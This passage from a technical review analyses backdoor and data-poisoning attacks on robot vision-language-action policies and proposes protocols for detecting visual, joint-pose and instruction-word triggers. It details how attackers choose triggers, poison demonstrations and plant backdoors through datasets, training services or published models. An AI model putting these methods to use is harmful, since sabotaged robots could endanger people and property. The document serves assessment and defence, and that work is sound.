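An and colleagues tried two kinds of harmful action. Pose-locking drives the arm towards a fixed position. Initial perturbation adds a small constant offset to the normal actions, so the hand just misses its target. An extra loss term keeps the length of the predicted direction vector close to normal, which prevents sudden changes of speed. Their plots show much smoother movement with this term, but the labelled speeds are implausible for a tabletop arm, at 6 to 7 metres a second even for normal motion.

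They explain the attack's success by saying that the generation process amplifies a small early error. This doesn't follow automatically. If only one block of actions $A$ is correct in a given situation, a perfectly trained network at a point $x$ predicts the direction

$$v(x,\tau) = \frac{A-x}{1-\tau}$$

which always leads from the current point to $A$. Normal later steps would therefore correct the early error. The attack probably works because training on the early steps also changes the later ones when the trigger is present, or because several blocks of actions are plausible and the later steps settle on one near the altered course. The paper's own tests fit this explanation. When the loss covered only a very short early part, the ASR was 23.9%, but it reached 100% with a longer part.

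### FlowHijack's results in simulation and on a Franka arm

The paper defines ASR as the share of triggered runs that fail. The table gives ASR as a percentage for π0 attacked with a version of *BadVLA* that An and colleagues adapted to flow matching.

| Trigger and attack | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object state, adapted BadVLA | 62.2 | 11.2 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
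| Object state, pose-locking | 57.8 | 100 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Object state, initial perturbation | 64.4 | 100 | 73.1 | 91.1 |
| Background, adapted BadVLA | 67.1 | 11.7 | 71.1 | 15.3 |
| Background, pose-locking | 88.9 | 97.8 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Background, initial perturbation | 88.9 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |

Clean success stayed close to that of the untampered model except on LIBERO-10, where it fell by 2.4 to 6.1 points for the new attacks in this table. The attack's advantage over the adapted BadVLA comes entirely from LIBERO-Goal, LIBERO-Spatial and the background trigger on LIBERO-10. The two attacks perform about equally on LIBERO-Object.

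An and colleagues attribute BadVLA's poor results to the vision-language model, which has learned to treat an upright cup and an inverted one as nearly the same. BadVLA has to counteract that training to force their features apart. This explanation is reasonable for the cup, but less so for a potted plant that is present in one image and missing from the other. *BadVLA*'s own mug trigger also worked well on OpenVLA.

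The adaptation may be partly responsible. As the paper describes it, the first stage pushes clean and triggered features apart but omits the original method's term for keeping clean features near their old values. The backdoored model's clean success on LIBERO-10 was between 69.6% and 74.7%, compared with 85.2% for the untampered model. In *BadVLA*, removing that term also lowered clean success. However, the adapted attack still succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with a white pixel block, which is an easy trigger.

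The scores also don't quite fit the stated definition. With the attack loss removed, the policy completed 84.4% of clean LIBERO-10 runs, yet the paper reports an ASR of 0.0%. If ASR counted every failed run, ordinary failures should have brought it to about 15%. An assessor should find out how the paper counted these failures before comparing its scores with others.

An and colleagues also changed the size of the inverted cup after training, in tests on LIBERO-Goal. The ASR stayed above 95% when the cup was between half and twice its original size, and fell to 21% at one hundredth of that size. GoBA's backdoor failed after a comparable change. The difference may be partly due to the models, since π0 policies usually also take images from a wrist camera, in which an object's apparent size changes throughout every demonstration.

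An and colleagues tested five desktop tasks and five kitchen tasks on a real Franka arm, with ten clean demonstrations of each. The triggers included an open drawer, an uncapped marker, a white bag in the background and a person wearing a watch. With the white bag in view, the gripper stopped short of an ink bottle and missed it. With a lid on a nearby cup, it closed just short of a bowl. These tests show that such triggers can work on a real arm. The paper reports that the tampered policies "consistently fail" when the trigger is present, but it doesn't give the number of runs or a success rate, so it is unclear how often the triggers work.

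### Why results on real arms range from 20% to 10 out of 10

Zhang and colleagues' study of industrial arms reports the highest physical score. Its abstract mentions VLAs, but they tested the attack on a visuomotor policy, which takes no instructions and is not a VLA.

The attacker altered five episodes, or 10% of the demonstrations, by adding a common workplace object away from the task area and changing part of the movement. Each arm then ran each task ten times with the trigger present. On a FANUC LR Mate, the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs each for sorting and boxing. On an xArm 6, it succeeded in 10 of 10 for sorting and 8 of 10 for boxing. Without the trigger, the arms completed the tasks in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs.

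The table compares these results with other physical tests in which an object was the trigger.

| Study | Arm and policy | Object and placement | Triggered runs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (DropVLA) | Franka, π0-fast | Blue cube that moved relative to the camera | 200 | Forced release | 20% |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | AgileX PiPER, π0.5 | Blue cup on the table, which the robot had to pick up | 80 | Cup placed on a plate | 57.5% |
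| An and colleagues | Franka, π0 | Background feature or state of a nearby object | Not reported | Task failed | "Consistently" |
| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC, visuomotor policy | Workplace object near the edge of the top camera's view | 20 | Attacker's chosen error | 18 of 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | xArm 6, visuomotor policy | Workplace object near the edge of the top camera's view | 20 | Attacker's chosen error | 18 of 20 |

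The table leaves out BackdoorVLA, from Li and colleagues, because its trigger also included a word.

Small samples explain only a little of the range. An attack that succeeds in all ten runs could have a true success rate as low as about 70%, but one with a true rate of 20% would almost certainly not produce the 36 successes in 40 runs recorded across both arms.

Placement probably matters more. In the industrial tests, the objects were at the upper right or the bottom of the top camera's image, away from where the robot was working. The study doesn't report moving them, and if they stayed there, the policy received nearly the same view of them in training and testing. DropVLA's cube, by contrast, shifted in the image as the arm moved.

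The policies also differ in how much data they learned from. A small visuomotor policy usually learns only from one task's demonstrations, so five altered episodes are a large share of its training data. π0-fast had already trained extensively on other robot data, and DropVLA poisoned only 4% of the new demonstrations.

Some attacks also have an easier definition of success to meet, since making a task fail is easier than getting the robot to place a cup on a plate. It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues counted drops or wrong placements. No study changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

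### Why position mattered for DropVLA but not for BadVLA

*BadVLA*'s pixel patch worked almost anywhere in the image, whereas DropVLA's red dot almost never worked in the centre.

This difference could come from the training methods. BadVLA only has to push the features of triggered images far from those of normal images, so a patch doesn't have to produce the same features when it is moved.

DropVLA has to make the policy open the gripper while the arm otherwise behaves normally. At a 5% poisoning rate, the policy learned this from about 22 episodes, all with the dot at the same pixels. It could fit those episodes equally well by responding to a red dot anywhere or only to red at those pixels. Thousands of clean images also train the policy to keep the gripper shut whatever is in the centre of the image.

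The two position tests may also have measured different things. Moving a trigger after training shows whether the backdoor works in places that the poisoned data didn't cover. Training a new policy for each position shows only that the attacker can choose the position freely. In GoBA's tests, trigger size made little difference when it was the same in training and testing, but a large difference when it wasn't. A claim that position or size "doesn't matter" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the trigger changed between training and testing.

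FlowHijack's inverted cup did keep an ASR of at least 95% after being moved, but it was moved only from the bottom left to the bottom centre or the left centre. FlowHijack also counts any task failure as a successful attack, as BadVLA does. Training DropVLA's attack with the dot in varied positions, then testing it in new ones, would show whether the lack of variety is the cause.

### Accidental activation

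Varying the trigger's appearance in the poisoned demonstrations may make a backdoor more reliable, but harmless objects may then activate it too. GoBA's response to unfamiliar packaging is one example. In FlowHijack, an upright cup and a cup lying on its side each gave an ASR of about 10%, although the backdoor was meant only for an inverted cup. An and colleagues treat this as evidence that the trigger is specific. But the rate is higher than the 2% to 6% of clean LIBERO-Goal runs in which the tampered policies failed. The cups may have partly activated the backdoor or just got in the way, and testing an untampered policy with the same cups would help to separate these explanations.

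The expected number of accidental activations in $N$ episodes is

$$N \times f \times a$$

where $f$ is the share of episodes in which a similar harmless object is in view and $a$ is the chance that it activates the backdoor. With a similar cup on the counter in 5% of episodes and an activation rate of 10%, a robot that performs 200 episodes a day would malfunction about once a day. Its owner might easily put this down to ordinary unreliability.

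An exact trigger such as a covered cup will also appear by chance. If it is present in 2% of episodes and always causes failure, the success rate falls by about two percentage points. That drop would be hard to notice in the overall rate, but the pattern would be obvious to someone who sorted the failed runs by what was on the counter.

### A test protocol for objects

The list of candidate triggers should include new objects on the table, the states of things that are always there (a drawer open or closed, a cup upright or inverted, a lid on or off), and the background, including bags and people's clothes. An assessor can use logs of unexplained failures to decide which to try first.

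A full grid of conditions quickly becomes too large. Six places, three distances, three angles and three kinds of light make 162 combinations for a single object. Repeating one combination many times is a poor alternative, because it may be one that never activates the backdoor. It is better to draw a new combination at random for each run. If a backdoor works in only 5% of combinations, the chance that 60 random ones all miss it is

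$$0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$$

The random draws should cover:

- the place of the object, including the edges of each camera's view, the area beside the target and the background
- its distance from the camera, from the nearest to the farthest place where it could reasonably stand
- its angle, and whether the arm or another object partly hides it
- the brightness, colour and direction of the light
- the task that the robot has to do

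The task belongs on this list because, when Zhou and colleagues put one triggered demonstration into only half of the tasks, the backdoor worked only in those tasks. Each run should contain a single copy of the object. As in the test for plain failure, each run needs a matching run without the object, and both runs should be repeated with an untampered policy.

If the suspect policy behaves strangely in one of these runs, the assessor should recreate that exact scene about ten times with each policy. Once the effect is reproducible, they can change one condition at a time to find its limits. It helps to save the images from each moment the policy made a prediction and note the object's position and size in them, because the same place on the table can look very different in images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera.

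Another useful check is to remove the object and leave everything else unchanged. If an attacker recorded all the poisoned demonstrations on one afternoon, the policy may have learned to respond to that day's light or table layout instead of to the object.

The assessor can then use the same scenes to measure accidental activation. If the suspected trigger is a red mug, suitable replacements would be a red bowl, a white mug of the same shape, a mug with a busy pattern and the original mug upside down. The assessor should count only the behaviour that the suspected trigger caused, such as reaching for the mug, and compare the rate with that of the untampered policy. Thirty runs without activation put the true rate for that replacement below about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the assessor would need about 300 such runs, which is practical in simulation but would take days on most real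 arms.

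## Testing joint positions and instruction words as triggers

An assessor can vary every object in the scene and still miss a trigger in the robot's joint readings or the instruction. An attacker can use either kind of trigger without adding an object that an operator could notice.

### State Backdoor: a slightly different starting pose

In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is the arm's joint configuration at the start of an episode. If the joints start slightly away from their usual angles, the policy fails its task. The attacker needs only data access during training, but somebody later has to put the arm into the chosen pose.

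Let $s_0$ be the six usual starting angles and $t$ the shift, so that the trigger pose is $s_0+t$. A large shift would look odd to an operator, and a very small one may be too hard for the policy to learn. The attacker gives each candidate shift a score, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{O}(t) = \lambda_1 f_1(t) + \lambda_2 f_2(t) + \lambda_3\, p(t), \qquad p(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert t\rVert^2 \le \delta \\ \left(\lVert t\rVert^2-\delta\right)^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

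The attacker cannot see the victim's model, so the attacker computes the first two terms with a stand-in model. $f_1$ is the stand-in's error in reproducing the failure actions from the shifted pose, and $f_2$ is its error in reproducing normal actions from the usual pose. The penalty $p$ applies only to shifts beyond the limit $\delta$, so the search keeps the shift small but does not minimize it. All three weights $\lambda$ were 1.

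A genetic algorithm then searches for a shift with a low score. It starts with 50 random shifts. In each of 300 rounds, it keeps the best shifts, blends them with one another and randomly changes some of the results.

The search probably doesn't balance all three aims. The formula for $f_2$ contains the usual pose but not the shift, so its value can differ between candidates only if the attacker retrains the stand-in for each one. The paper describes evaluating each candidate after 10,000 training steps. For 50 candidates and 300 rounds, that would be 150 million steps, far too many for the reported search times of 1.7 to 2.6 hours. If the attacker instead trained the stand-in once, $f_2$ was the same for every candidate and did not affect the choice.

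Many different shifts probably work. In tests on four tasks, this search led to ASRs of 88% to 92%, and three other search methods led to 80% to 89%. Changing the stand-in model hardly affected the result. An assessor therefore can't expect to find the attacker's pose by running the same search.

The attacker creates the failure actions by reversing the sign of every number in a normal demonstration. If the numbers are joint displacements, as the paper describes them, the arm moves away from where it should go. On SmolVLA, reversed actions worked much better than random ones, which lowered the ASR to between 68% and 76% and damaged clean performance. Reversed actions follow a consistent pattern that the policy can learn.

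A starting pose works as a trigger only until the arm moves, whereas an object such as a mug stays in view. This is still enough for *State Backdoor*'s stated aim of making the task fail, because the first action chunk sends the arm the wrong way and the errors probably compound from there.

### What State Backdoor measured

The physical tests used an SO-101, a low-cost arm with 3D-printed parts, and five tasks: putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg, and pushing a tennis ball between two others. Each task had 100 demonstrations, and the poisoning rate was 10%. The table gives averages over the five tasks, in per cent. The last two columns are for attacks triggered by visible objects.

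| Model | Clean success, untampered | Clean success, State Backdoor | ASR, State Backdoor | ASR, BadVLA | ASR, TrojanRobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 82.6 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 63.9 | 51.7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 88.1 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 69.5 | 60.6 |
| SmolVLA | 91.3 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| π0 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 66.9 | 54.2 |

ACT and Diffusion Policy are imitation-learning policies that take no written instruction, so they are not VLAs, although the paper counts them as such. The individual attack success rates range from 89.5% to 98.3%. The paper reports 100 trials per task, but 100 pass-or-fail trials would give whole percentages, so it is unclear how many runs each figure represents.

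*State Backdoor* attributes its lead over visual triggers to changes in lighting and viewpoint, which alter an object's appearance but not the joint readings. The LIBERO results fit this explanation, because the lead is small in simulation, where the camera image varies much less. *State Backdoor* averaged 82.2% over the five models and four suites, compared with 81.7% for BadVLA and 79.3% for TrojanRobot.

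However, some of the LIBERO scores are hard to interpret. On the long tasks, the tampered ACT policy failed 51.7% of runs without the trigger, yet its ASR was 45.7%. If ASR were the share of triggered runs that fail, the trigger would have made the policy more reliable. Either the attack had no effect on these tasks, or the ASR left out some failures.

OpenVLA takes no joint readings, so *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026), which repeats several attacks, had to write the joint angles into the instruction. *State Backdoor* reports an ASR of over 92% for OpenVLA on every real task but doesn't explain how the angles reached the model. The policy may have recognised the shifted arm in the camera image, which would make the trigger partly visual, or *State Backdoor* may have added a joint input.

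The paper also has no results for an untampered policy starting from the shifted pose, so it's unclear how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor. It doesn't give the size of the shift in degrees or the value of $\delta$ either. The arm looks natural in the paper's photographs, but they aren't enough to judge whether the shift would fall within a robot's normal tolerances.

Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated the attack on SmolVLA with recordings from two tasks on an SO-100 arm. At a 20% poisoning rate, the ASR was 86% for sorting cubes and 74% for picking and placing. They calculated it from 100 stored camera frames per task, counting a success when the first predicted action was close to the failure action. This confirms that a policy can learn to respond to a shifted joint reading. But they supplied the trigger reading at every step, regardless of the arm's actual position, which someone who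 only sets the starting pose can't do.

### Could a technician set the pose?

*State Backdoor* assumes that a maintenance technician activates the backdoor. Technicians do reset and calibrate joints, often in workshops that outsiders can't enter. The paper adds that visual triggers would also need an insider, but this is less convincing because a visitor could wear or carry one.

If the robot's software drives the arm to a stored home position before every episode, a technician can't activate the backdoor by posing the arm by hand, because the arm leaves that pose before the policy runs. The technician would have to change the stored position instead, and every episode would then fail until someone corrected it. The operator would probably suspect bad calibration, and correcting the calibration would stop the failures.

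Someone with this much access could sabotage the robot more simply by loosening a joint. A backdoor is easier to deny and leaves no physical damage, but the technician or an accomplice must have altered the training data beforehand. Controlling the robot's software seems more practical, because an attacker could then command the pose remotely for a single episode.

### How often the robot would reach the pose by accident

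The shift has to be small enough to escape notice, but a small shift is also easier to reach by accident. As a simple model, suppose that the starting pose varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, and that the backdoor activates once the pose is more than halfway from the usual one to the trigger. The chance of accidental activation is then

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\lVert t\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)$$

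where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of $2\sigma$ would activate the backdoor in 16% of normal episodes, $4\sigma$ in 2.3% and $6\sigma$ in 0.13%. For a robot that performs 200 episodes a day, these rates mean about 32 failures a day, between four and five a day, and one every four days.

In the physical tests, clean success fell by only 1.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that the backdoor was rarely activated by accident in the laboratory. But the paper doesn't report how much the arm's starting pose varied. If the researchers returned the arm to almost the same angles every time, worn joints or a careless operator could activate the backdoor more often.

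The arm might also pass through the trigger pose mid-task. Clean demonstrations make this less likely to activate the backdoor along the usual paths, because they pair those joint readings with correct actions, but they don't protect against it on a new path around an obstacle.

Contact with the ground can also act as a trigger in a different kind of system. In simulation, *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) trained a four-legged robot's planner to send the robot toward a stand-in for a person after its feet detected a patch of small stones. The planner did so in 76.25% of triggered test samples.

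### Planted behaviour as proof of ownership

*State Backdoor* also proposes using a planted response as a dataset watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner of a dataset recognise policies trained on it. The owner adds episodes with a secret starting pose and a chosen response. To check a suspect policy, the owner tries candidate poses and ranks them by how closely the robot's behaviour matches that response. The secret pose ranked first in 97.3% of checks and among the top ten in 99.7%. Long fine-tuning gradually weakened the mark.

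The paper gives probabilities of around $10^{-14}$ that random guessing would produce such matches. But to accuse someone of using a dataset without permission, the owner would also need to know how often policies that never trained on it respond the same way. The watermark is also a safety problem because everyone who trains on the dataset gets a robot that may misbehave from one particular pose.

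*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with GuardVLA, which marks the model instead of the dataset. The owner trains the policy on camera images that contain a faint hidden pattern and leaves the correct actions unchanged. To check a suspect copy, the owner replaces the layer that passes image features to the language model with a special projector, and the part that produces actions with a classifier. The classifier then gives a probability that the model carries the mark, without the robot having to move.

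To train the projector and classifier, the owner also needs an unmarked model and one trained with random hidden messages. From these, the classifier learns to detect one particular mark rather than respond to any altered image. Sun and colleagues tested the method on OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter and π0.5 in LIBERO, and report that the mark survives later fine-tuning.

A watermark like the one in *State Backdoor* is a backdoor in the sense used here, whatever its owner intends, but GuardVLA's mark isn't, because no trigger changes what the robot does. An assessor who finds a backdoor can't infer malice from the behaviour alone, but should still report it as a hazard and ask the dataset's supplier about it.

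### One strange word in the instruction

The instruction is the other input that doesn't appear in the scene. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) used the made-up word "!Imperio" as a trigger on a real SO-101 arm whose task was to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square.

They first fine-tuned SmolVLA on 320 clean episodes. They then trained three more policies from that model, using the same episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones, respectively. Each poisoned episode repeated the first observation of a normal episode, put the trigger word at the front of the instruction and replaced every action with the same fixed joint position. They tested each policy in 120 runs, 30 without the trigger word and 90 with it at the front, in the middle or at the end of the instruction. A run succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

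| Poisoned episodes | Success without the word (%) | Success with the word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50 | 27.8 |
| 1 | about 50 | 6.7 |
| 3 | about 50 | 0.0 |

The word alone therefore cut the unpoisoned policy's success rate by about 22 points. With one poisoned episode, the drop was about 43 points, so the poisoning accounts for only about 21 of those points. The paper's abstract emphasises the fall to 6.7% and leaves out the 27.8%.

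It is also doubtful whether one episode implanted the intended behaviour. Bühler and Schutera compared the policies' predicted joint angles with recorded ones, on a scale where 1 was the closest match they measured and 0 the worst. With the trigger word, the one-episode policy still scored 0.94, the same as without it. The arm moved roughly as it should but wasn't precise enough to complete the task. The policy may have partly learned the backdoor, or it may just have become more sensitive to strange words.

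Three poisoned episodes had a much clearer effect. The policy failed all 90 triggered runs, its trajectory score fell to 0.17, and the arm locked into one position. The trigger word worked anywhere in the instruction, although it had always come first in training.

The claim that clean performance was unaffected is less well supported. Each policy was run only 30 times, so a measured success rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

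### Why studies disagree about words

In *DropVLA*, Xu and colleagues found text triggers unreliable. One poisoned episode implanted the backdoor in only one of three policies. Their experiment differs from the "!Imperio" study in almost every respect, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

| | Bühler and Schutera | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolVLA, about 450 million parameters | OpenVLA-OFT, about 7 billion parameters |
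| Tasks | One, on a real arm | Ten, in LIBERO-Spatial |
| Training episodes | 320 clean, plus 1 or 3 poisoned | 432, of which about 1, 5 or 22 were poisoned |
| Trigger | "!Imperio" at the front | "carefully" at the end |
| What the word had to cause | One fixed joint position throughout | An open gripper during a carry |
| What counted for the attacker | Task not completed in 30 seconds | Release within 0.05 seconds |
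| Policies trained per poisoning level | 1 | 3 |
| Attack success | 93.3% with 1 poisoned episode, 100% with 3 | Averages of 31% with 1, 67% with about 5 and 100% with about 22 |

The most important difference is probably the target. The target for "!Imperio" was always the same joint position, so the policy could learn the link without using the rest of its input. *DropVLA* adds "carefully" to the instruction for a whole episode but changes the gripper labels only in certain parts of it. The policy therefore has to learn to respond to the word only while the arm is holding something.

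The amount of training also favoured "!Imperio". Its policies trained for 100,000 steps on clean data, then 40,000 on the poisoned mixture. The batch size isn't reported, but with eight examples per step, a single poisoned episode would have supplied about 1,000 examples. In *DropVLA*'s smallest test, perhaps 140 examples carried the backdoor. SmolVLA had also largely learned the clean task before the poisoned training began, so the poisoned episodes were the main thing left to learn.

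Model size might matter as well, but nobody has tested the same word, target and data on both models.

The number of policies each study trained explains much of the contradiction. With about five poisoned episodes, the word "carefully" worked almost perfectly as a trigger in two of *DropVLA*'s three policies and hardly at all in the third. A study that trains a single policy with three poisoned episodes could therefore easily get complete success. The 90 triggered runs give a precise result for that policy, but they do not measure how often another training run would produce the same backdoor.

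When An and colleagues chose visual triggers for *FlowHijack*, they made the broader claim that VLAs are often "vision-dominant", meaning that small changes in wording affect them less than changes in the image. They base this on earlier analyses and on preliminary studies for which they give no figures. However, a policy's ordinary sensitivity to wording is weak evidence of how it will respond to a word that an attacker has trained it to obey. An unfamiliar word also considerably affected the unpoisoned SmolVLA policy.

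Other results contradict the claim more directly. When Li and colleagues tested each part of BackdoorVLA's trigger separately, the word alone made the robot complete the attacker's task in 66.7% of runs on average, compared with 46.2% for the object alone and 58.4% for both together. *TrapVLA* also used phrases in the instruction as triggers and caused the intended failures in more than 90% of runs on a real arm. An assessor has no good reason to skip testing words, although they can be unreliable triggers when there is very little poisoned data.

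An and colleagues' practical objection is stronger. An attacker can't easily put a strange word into someone else's instruction unnoticed. The attacker could choose a word that users say anyway, such as "carefully", but then couldn't control when the backdoor activates. If the robot gets its instructions from a planning program rather than a person, the attacker could also compromise that program.

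### Sweeping the starting poses

The assessor first needs the range of starting joint angles that the robot's procedures allow, or the range in its logs if the procedures set no limit. As with a forced release, the easiest test uses stored images, in this case from the start of episodes. The assessor changes only the joint readings and compares the predicted action chunks. A successful attack should have an obvious effect. In Syeda and Elmahallawy's re-run of *State Backdoor*, triggered actions differed from normal ones by an average of 14 to 19 standardised units, where one unit is the usual spread of an action value.

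The shift may involve all six joints, so moving one at a time could miss it. Testing five angles for each joint would take $5^6$, or 15,625, combinations, so random poses are a better start. How many the assessor needs depends on how precisely the arm must match the trigger:

- If the backdoor responds across half of the allowed range of every joint, one pose in 64 activates it, and 190 random poses have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.
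- If it responds across only a quarter of each range, one pose in 4,096 activates it, and the assessor needs about 12,300 poses.

Testing 12,300 poses with stored images takes just over an hour at three predictions a second. That many runs on a real arm would not be feasible.

Changing the joint readings while keeping the image fixed isolates the joint input, but it creates a mismatch that never occurs on a real robot. The assessor should also move the arm in simulation, so that the images and readings agree. Only this second test is useful for a policy without a joint input. If the policy fails only when the image changes too, the trigger may be the arm's appearance.

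The assessor should then test suspicious poses in full runs on the physical arm, with an untampered policy starting from exactly the same angles as a control. Between runs, the starting pose should move in small steps from the normal one toward the suspicious one. If the suspect policy abruptly switches from success to failure and the control does not, that is good evidence of a backdoor. Recording the starting angles of every episode in normal use also helps, because the poses in a run of failures after maintenance can then be compared with earlier ones.

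### Varying the instructions

Stored images are just as useful for testing words. The set should include images from the start of the task and from the middle of a carry, since a trigger like *DropVLA*'s may work only while the robot is holding something. OpenVLA's language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, and adding each one to a single instruction would take about three hours at three predictions a second. This might reveal part of a trigger phrase, though it wouldn't test every possible phrase.

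Syeda and Elmahallawy measured how exact the wording has to be. Their backdoor needed a shifted joint reading together with the word DISRUPT in square brackets at the end of the instruction. With the shifted reading present throughout, the results were:

| Change to the trigger word | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| Lower-case letters, or extra spaces inside the brackets | 69 |
| Moved to the middle of the instruction | 52 |
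| Moved to the front | 20 |
| Another word in brackets that was not in the training data | 10 to 48 |
| Ordinary phrases with a similar meaning, without brackets | 0 |

The policy had learned to respond to the form of the trigger and not to its meaning. Paraphrasing the instruction would therefore have missed this backdoor completely, whereas an arbitrary word in brackets might have exposed it. A useful set of variations includes:

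- paraphrases of the whole instruction
- common additions such as "please", "now" and "carefully"
- invented words and rare names
- unusual punctuation, brackets and capital letters
- each added word at the front, in the middle and at the end

Each variation also needs a run on an unpoisoned policy, because "!Imperio" nearly halved the success rate of one such policy. A backdoor is more likely if one word, or a group of words with the same form, produces the same wrong movement each time.

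Some tests should draw a new pose and a new wording together, because a backdoor may need both. Syeda and Elmahallawy's backdoor never activated with the shifted joint reading alone, and they report the same for the word alone. Trying many poses with the standard instruction would have missed it, as would trying many words from the standard pose. Testing pairs makes the search much longer. If one pose in 64 and one wording in 100 would work, only one random pair in 6,400 activates the backdoor. The assessor can still test that many pairs with stored images, then run the few suspicious ones on the arm.

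## Tracing where poisoned data could enter and how much is enough

No set of tests can cover every object, pose and phrase. An assessor can narrow the search by finding out who handled the training data and the weights, because each of those people could plant only certain kinds of backdoor.

### A contributor to a shared dataset

People who contribute demonstrations can change the images, instructions, joint readings and actions in their own episodes. They can't choose the model, loss function or number of training steps, and they may never learn who uses their data. DropVLA, GoBA, BackdoorVLA and State Backdoor all work within these limits. Zhou and colleagues developed GoBA partly because most earlier attacks assumed full access to the model.

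Dilution is a serious problem for this attacker. OpenVLA's base training used 970,000 episodes, so five poisoned ones would be about 0.0005% of the data. All four attacks poisoned small sets of demonstrations for particular tasks, so their results are weak evidence about whether poisoning would work in a dataset that large. A small dataset for one popular robot is a more promising target, because a laboratory might fine-tune on it without adding much other data.

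Unless the trigger appears on its own where the robot works, someone also has to present it. A contributor usually can't enter the building, so the attack needs an accomplice on site.

### A hired training service

*BadVLA* assumes that the attacker is an outside firm that receives a client's demonstrations and returns a finished policy. The firm can add triggered examples, change the loss function or alter the optimisation, and none of this will appear in the client's own copy of the data. *TrapVLA* and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also need this much control.

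*BadVLA* assumes the attacker has no influence on deployment. This assumption fits its mug trigger, which an accomplice could carry into the room, much better than its pixel block, which somebody would have to insert into the camera's images. Unlike an anonymous contributor, the firm can see the robot, the tasks and the room in the client's demonstrations, so it can choose a trigger that looks natural there.

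An attack classified as data poisoning may also require control over training. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, by Li and colleagues, lists BadVLA among attacks that inject poisoned samples into the demonstrations. But BadVLA also needs its own loss function and a two-stage training procedure, so someone who only contributes data couldn't carry it out.

### The publisher of a base model or adapter

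A publisher controls every weight in the model but not what the user does with it afterwards, so the backdoor has to survive the user's fine-tuning. This is the aim of *Inject Once Survive Later*. In *FlowHijack*, An and colleagues also assume that the attacker publishes the model. An adapter, a small file of LoRA corrections that users add to a base model, can carry a backdoor too.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, describe an attack for this route. The attacker runs clean data through a finished OpenVLA policy and finds the neurons that hardly respond, which account for about 1.8% of the trainable parameters. The attacker then trains only those parameters, using 200 triggered examples.

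Chen and colleagues claim that the policy's normal abilities are "perfectly preserved", but their results contradict this. On LIBERO-Spatial, the tampered policy's clean success rate was 78.1%, compared with 91.5% for an untampered one. A neuron that is quiet before backdoor training may not stay quiet once its weights change. The targeted attack success rate was 72.5%.

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model could reach many robots but doesn't know what will be around them. So the best triggers for this attacker are ones that occur in most homes, such as the open drawer in FlowHijack.

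The research literature is a poor guide to how often attackers use these routes. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems up to 15 August 2026, but warn that such counts reflect researchers' attention, not how often incidents occur.

### Three ways to poison a demonstration

The simplest method is to edit an existing recording by adding a trigger and changing the actions. DropVLA changes the gripper labels, and State Backdoor reverses the movements. The edits can be small. *SilentDrift* exploits the way the robot carries out a whole action chunk without a new image, which lets small errors in its relative movements add up. An error of 1 mm per action becomes 8 mm over an eight-action chunk and 5 cm over a 50-action one. Edited actions no longer quite match the images, so replaying them may expose the attack.

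An attacker can also record new demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour, as Zhou and colleagues did for GoBA, so that only the instruction is wrong. An automatic check for jerky or impossible movements would find nothing, but a person who read the instruction and watched the video would probably notice the mismatch.

Clean-label poisoning leaves the actions and the instruction correct. The attacker adds a mark only to images in which the demonstrator already takes the action the attacker wants. The policy may then learn to take that action when the mark appears, even in situations where the action is wrong.

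*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated car-racing game. A small image network learned to choose among five actions, including "gas" and "brake", by imitating another trained program's driving. The attacker placed a 3×3-pixel patch in the top left corner of 5% of the "gas" images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The control rate in the table is the percentage of patched images for which the policy chose "gas".

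| Patch in the training data | Average reward without the trigger | Control rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841.3 | 30.8 |
| Red | 839.0 | 96.5 |
| Fixed random noise | 836.6 | 80.4 |

The average reward without the trigger hardly changed, so an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the backdoor. This reward stayed fairly stable until the patch was on 70% to 80% of the "gas" images, and collapsed when it was on all of them. Kalra and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning makes training unstable. A simpler explanation for the final collapse is that the network never received a "gas" image without the patch, so it learned not to accelerate unless the patch was there.

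Planting this backdoor requires much less access than using it effectively. Showing the red patch in 100 randomly chosen frames lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited for frames in which the policy gave a very high probability to an action other than "gas", the average reward fell to −4,732. The standard error was 1,179 over 100 runs, so a minority of runs with extremely low rewards probably accounts for most of this drop. To time the trigger this way, the attacker must read the policy's action probabilities and edit its camera images while it is driving.

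On a robot arm, an attacker could mark images in which the gripper correctly opens over a plate, hoping that the policy will later drop a bowl whenever the mark appears. This may be harder than in the racing game. The bowl's position above the plate already predicts that the gripper should open, so learning the mark would improve the network's predictions less. The method also can't add a movement that the demonstrations don't contain. Kalra and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish how well the method would work on a VLA.

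### Why BadVLA's simpler attacks ruined the policy

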